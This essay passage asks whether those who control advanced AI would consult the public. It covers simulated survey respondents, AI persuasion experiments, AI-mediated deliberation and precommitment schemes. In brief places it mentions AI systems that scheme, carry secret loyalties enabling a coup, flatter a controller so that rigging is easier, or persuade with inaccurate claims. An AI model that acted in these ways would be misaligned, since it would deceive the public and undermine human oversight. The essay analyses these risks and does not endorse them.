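More detail about a person doesn't always help a model predict their answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models on new kinds of questions after they were given a particular person's answers to many earlier ones. These "digital twins" scored 0.748 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographics and 0.629 for random guessing. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that one large set of twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

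A ruler choosing between two policies only needs to know which one more people prefer, and the models predict this better than they predict individuals. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions that were new to a survey or had been missing from its previous round. The spread of simulated answers was detectably wrong on nearly all of them, but the rankings were informative. The simulated public was also far too well informed. One model predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about "Homeland", one of the survey's subjects, but the true figure was 56 per cent.

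Simulated publics can also miss unusual people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent in two American surveys was from the most similar simulated one. All six models left some real people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a simple program that picked each answer at random, in proportion to how often real respondents gave it, though the program used real answers that the models had not seen. Some models produced too many typical people. A ruler who relied on such simulations could get the averages right and still miss people with unusual combinations of views, who may raise points that nobody else had considered.

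Controllers with much better AI could presumably predict public opinion much better, and they could add surveillance. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that AI could let autocrats process huge amounts of information centrally, which the Soviet Union could not do. But preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, would contaminate the data. A system trained on what frightened people say will predict what they say next rather than what they believe, and people who know they are monitored at home may become careful there too.

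### Opinions that do not exist yet

Prediction works best when people already have an opinion. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model was good at filling in people's missing answers but worse at predicting answers to questions that nobody had ever asked. Most people have never thought about whether to spend the solar system's resources on longer lives or on more lives. A ruler would learn little from their instant answers, real or simulated, about what they would think after a year of argument.

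Deliberation changes opinions more in some cases than in others. In Zeguo it barely changed the list of projects. But *DeliberationBench* (2026), which proposes judging chatbots' influence on people against the results of deliberative polls, notes that average opinions in such polls quite often change substantially. The changes could be larger over a long reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

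A controller might also try to simulate the deliberation. *Convergence and Compromise* expects that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. Present systems fall far short of this. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on two South Korean nuclear reactors, and put the agents through the same procedure. The agents failed to match the real panel's opinions even before the discussion, and they gave too little weight to arguments they were told came from their peers.

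Better agents may overcome this, but someone would still have to check them against real deliberation. A controller who wants to know people's considered views would therefore have a lasting reason to let people argue freely. She wouldn't need to involve everyone, because a few random samples of several hundred people would probably be enough to check a simulation. She could also keep the results to herself.

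A controller would also have to want the answer. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. They suspect that most people today would reject the idea of open-ended moral reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or dislike the person it would turn them into. If controllers are like most people in this way, they least want the one kind of information that AI can't easily supply.

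### Obedience without consent

Von Knebel reviews explanations of why elites shared power. Elites needed soldiers, taxes and educated workers, and they granted political rights partly to get them. For example, most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Automated armies and workplaces would remove much of this need. The history is suggestive, though von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. It also concerns voting, which takes much more power from rulers than consultation does, so rulers might keep consulting the public long after they had ended elections.

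Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar argument in conversation with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. A government can lock a worker up, but it can't use her labour without her. Anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country therefore needs many people to cooperate, and their reluctance limits how terrible the project can be. If AI systems can do all the work, a small group can do things that nearly everyone else finds abhorrent.

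Others doubt that machines can replace consent so completely. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, suggests that states with robot soldiers may easily identify and destroy dissenters. One commenter replied that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill them or drive them out. On this view, insurgents can always make legitimacy matter again. Another commenter thought a ruler who wanted only raw materials would care much less about legitimacy, because people would matter less to the economy than mines and robots.

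Both could be right about different rulers. A controller who refuses to commit mass killing needs some consent if her opponents can still sabotage her machines. Von Knebel mentions that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside the state, which would allow that threat to continue. But a controller with very good surveillance might not need mass killing, since she could find the few saboteurs individually.

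Even where people can still cause trouble, a ruler can pay them not to. Von Knebel compares this to the Gulf states, where governments provide services to secure their position, and thinks such autocracies might be the most stable kind. Hadshar describes an America that still holds elections, but where nobody has a job and candidates compete to offer the best handouts. People are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what everyone believes. These rulers have good reason to find out which handouts people prefer, but no reason to consult them on what the country's wealth should be used for.

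The remaining practical motives seem even weaker. If machines replace local officials, the controller no longer needs citizens to report corrupt ones, though she may still want them to report faulty machines. She also has little reason to share the blame for an unpopular choice if nobody can punish her for it.

### Fellow controllers and foreign powers

Advanced AI does less to reduce controllers' dependence on one another. If several people share control of the most capable AI, each must consider what the others will accept, and Elster's observations about public argument apply to them directly. A controller who wants a galaxy for herself will probably have to give the others a more respectable reason than her own desire for it.

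Disagreement among the controllers could produce real deliberation within the group, but they would include the public only if public opinion gave some of them an advantage. Suppose four members of a ruling council of seven want to lengthen existing lives and three want to create new ones. The three might call for a public assembly, hoping it would side with them. But its support would change nothing unless at least one of the four cared what the public thought, or all seven had agreed beforehand to let the assembly settle their disputes.

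Rival controllers could also split the resources. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical bargain in which people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way, and those who want as much total happiness as possible get the other galaxies that humans can reach. Both sides end up close to what they want, and neither has to persuade the other or ask the public. Hadshar adds that AI systems might be able to enforce such deals forever, although it isn't clear that this is technically possible. If they can, rivalry would no longer give the controllers a reason to deliberate once they had signed a deal.

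The rivalry may also end with one person in control, who would have no colleagues left to convince. Hadshar describes how companies might replace staff with AI systems loyal to a few people, who could then fight among themselves.

Foreign powers could give a controller reason to consult the public only while some of them remain independent. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with states that organised themselves differently. A controller who faced such rivals might consult her people to look better by comparison, or because a foreign government made it a condition of trade. But foreign governments mostly want to know whether she will attack them, and they could settle for guarantees that she won't.

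### Rulers who justify themselves to themselves

The political scientist Rodney Barker argues in *Legitimating Identities* (2001) that rulers put at least as much effort into justifying their power to themselves as to ordinary subjects. On his account, much of the ceremony, architecture and portraiture around a ruler helps her see herself as someone who ought to rule. Automation would not remove this motive, because a controller with a perfectly loyal army may still want to believe that she deserves her power.

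But she can believe this without thinking anyone has consented. Kings have claimed to rule by God's will or by right of birth, and a controller might claim to rule because she is the most competent. Only a ruler who thinks power requires the people's agreement has this kind of reason to ask for it.

Even dictators usually claim to have the public's agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which "would have looked bizarre even 200 years ago". The people who may come to control advanced AI grew up with this norm, and some of them would probably feel like usurpers if they ignored it. But because the norm is so recent, it could disappear.

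How long the norm of consulting the public lasts depends partly on why it spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values may have spread because they suit an industrial economy, or because countries adopted them to make trade easier and war less likely. If so, the norm could fade when human labour loses its economic value and one group no longer needs to please the others. They also consider that liberal values may have spread largely by historical accident, in which case the norm's future is hard to predict. Controllers who used AI to lock in their own values early might preserve the norm far longer than it would otherwise last.

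A managed ritual also serves self-justification worse than any other motive. A controller who rigs her assembly may fool a foreign government, but she knows what she did. If she honestly wants to know whether people accept her rule, she has to give them a safe chance to say no. Many rulers are not that honest with themselves, and their staff may do the rigging for them. AI advisers that have learned to please her could make this easier.

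A conscientious controller might also decide that consulting AI is morally better than consulting people. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought's newsletter, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could become wiser and more virtuous than humans, and that humans are unlikely to solve the hardest moral problems or to act on the solutions. He would therefore hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that keep revising their values in response to arguments. Before handing over these decisions, he wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy and will not lock in their current values. He also wants them to prove themselves first on less important decisions, such as running a company.

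Bentham's Bulldog compares this to representative democracy, in which voters also hand decisions to someone else, but the comparison leaves out voters' power to take those decisions back at the next election. The public would still matter under his proposal. If there are no moral facts, he wants the systems to weigh moral theories by how many people would accept each one after ideal reflection. Somebody would have to find out those numbers or trust a prediction that is very difficult to check.

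### Manufacturing assent

A controller who does want public agreement could use AI to produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had been paid to research the issues. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, it still moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did.

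The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People mostly could not tell which persuaders were misleading them.

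After talking to an AI, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it. In an assembly of 1,000 people with 600 opponents, the same rate would raise support from 40 per cent to 69 per cent, provided no supporters changed sides. The controller would get the answer she wanted even if every participant could speak freely and vote in secret.

Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't matter to a ruler who needs a majority on a single day, but one who wanted lasting agreement would have to keep persuading people. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and people who distrust the controller might refuse to talk to her AI at all.

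Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and could leave people better informed if the claims are true. But they worry that the companies supplying the systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. AI controllers would be the suppliers, so unless other people had comparable systems, each participant in a public reflection might be debating an AI that argues for the controllers' positions.

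### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people find out what they agree on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to do this. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, it works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
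2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as if it were counting votes in an election, and shows the group one or more winners.
5. Members vote and write criticisms, which the system uses to draft and select a revised statement.

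The original trial involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

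The groups had no more than five members, but Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to include many more people. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make it easier to see where an opinion had dropped out. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Tessler and colleagues warn that large groups might produce bland statements.

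A dishonest controller could interfere with the machine at several points. Suppose she wants to begin settling other galaxies at once, and three of the 32 drafts recommend waiting. If she deletes only those three, the predicted election among the remaining drafts is still fair. The group sees a well-written statement that most of its members like, and nobody knows that delay was an option. She could also train the ranking model to underestimate support for delay. Tessler and colleagues would guard against such errors by showing people the predictions about them and letting them make corrections.

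The participants in the trial never spoke to each other directly. This can make people more candid, but it also keeps them apart, as China's complaint channels do. If the machine misrepresents the group, its members have no other way to find out that they agree.

Critics also object to designing AI mediators to maximise agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe that this goal may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. The long reflection doesn't require everyone to agree, so a mediator that always searched for the most acceptable wording could hide the disagreements that most need further thought.

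Some researchers want to hand more of the process to AI. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would save time, but a person whose representative did all the arguing might not change her own mind or understand why its position had changed. The result would then be closer to a prediction of public opinion than to public deliberation.

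Outsiders could test whether a controller was using such tools honestly by running a separate deliberative poll with human moderators and balanced materials, as *DeliberationBench* suggests for chatbots. They could then check whether participants' opinions shifted in the same direction as those of people who used the controller's tools. A large difference would be a warning sign. But the test only works if the controller can't silence the outsiders who run it.

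### Promises made in advance

Most reasons to consult weaken as a controller becomes more secure, so the best time to obtain a commitment to consult is before anyone is secure. Nobody knows then who will win, so even ambitious people have a reason to protect the losers, because they might be among them.

Suppose two groups are competing to control the most capable AI. A group that wins and does as it pleases gets 100, and the loser gets nothing. If the winner has to hold a real public reflection and respect the result, it gets 80 and the loser gets 40. A group whose chance of winning is p expects 100p without the commitment, and with it

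80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p.

A group does better with the commitment whenever its chance of winning is less than two-thirds. With equal chances, each group expects 60 with the commitment and 50 without it, so both should sign. A group with an 80 per cent chance would refuse, because it expects 80 without the commitment and only 72 with it. These numbers are invented, but a clear leader will generally have less reason to sign. After the contest, the winner gains 20 by breaking its promise, so the promise has to be hard to break.

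Pinochet's 1988 plebiscite was a commitment of this kind, and it held because other people could count the votes and refuse his orders. AI controllers would need something that did the same job. Several arrangements might help:

- Developers could build the most capable systems to refuse to begin irreversible projects until the reflection was over. The controllers would then have to defeat their own machines to break the promise.
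- Several independent bodies could each hold part of the control over those systems. Hadshar favours giving different branches of government access to the best AI, so that one branch can't outmanoeuvre the rest.
- People who don't depend on the controllers could choose the participants, run the discussions and publish the arguments. Participants could have AI advisers that the controllers didn't supply.
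- The commitment could name in advance the results that would stop or change a project, which would leave less room to reinterpret an unwelcome answer.

Each arrangement has problems. Machines that refuse orders could enforce a badly designed procedure forever, so people would need a way to amend the commitment. Hadshar warns that efforts to restrain one group can strengthen another. For instance, secret loyalties in AI systems could help a company stage a coup, but a well-meaning company might also use them to disable systems that a government was abusing. Government oversight of AI companies could make a company coup less likely but government abuse of power more likely.

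An effective commitment would also make the controllers less secure, since someone or something could stop them. A controller who could remove the restraint would keep it only if she wanted to. She might want to if she saw herself as someone who keeps promises, or if she and her colleagues each feared what the others would do without it. She might also keep it if she were so rich that a delay hardly affected her comfort.

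Great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. A controller might also want more than any amount of wealth could provide, such as ever more galaxies or copies of herself, and each century of public reflection would delay her getting them.
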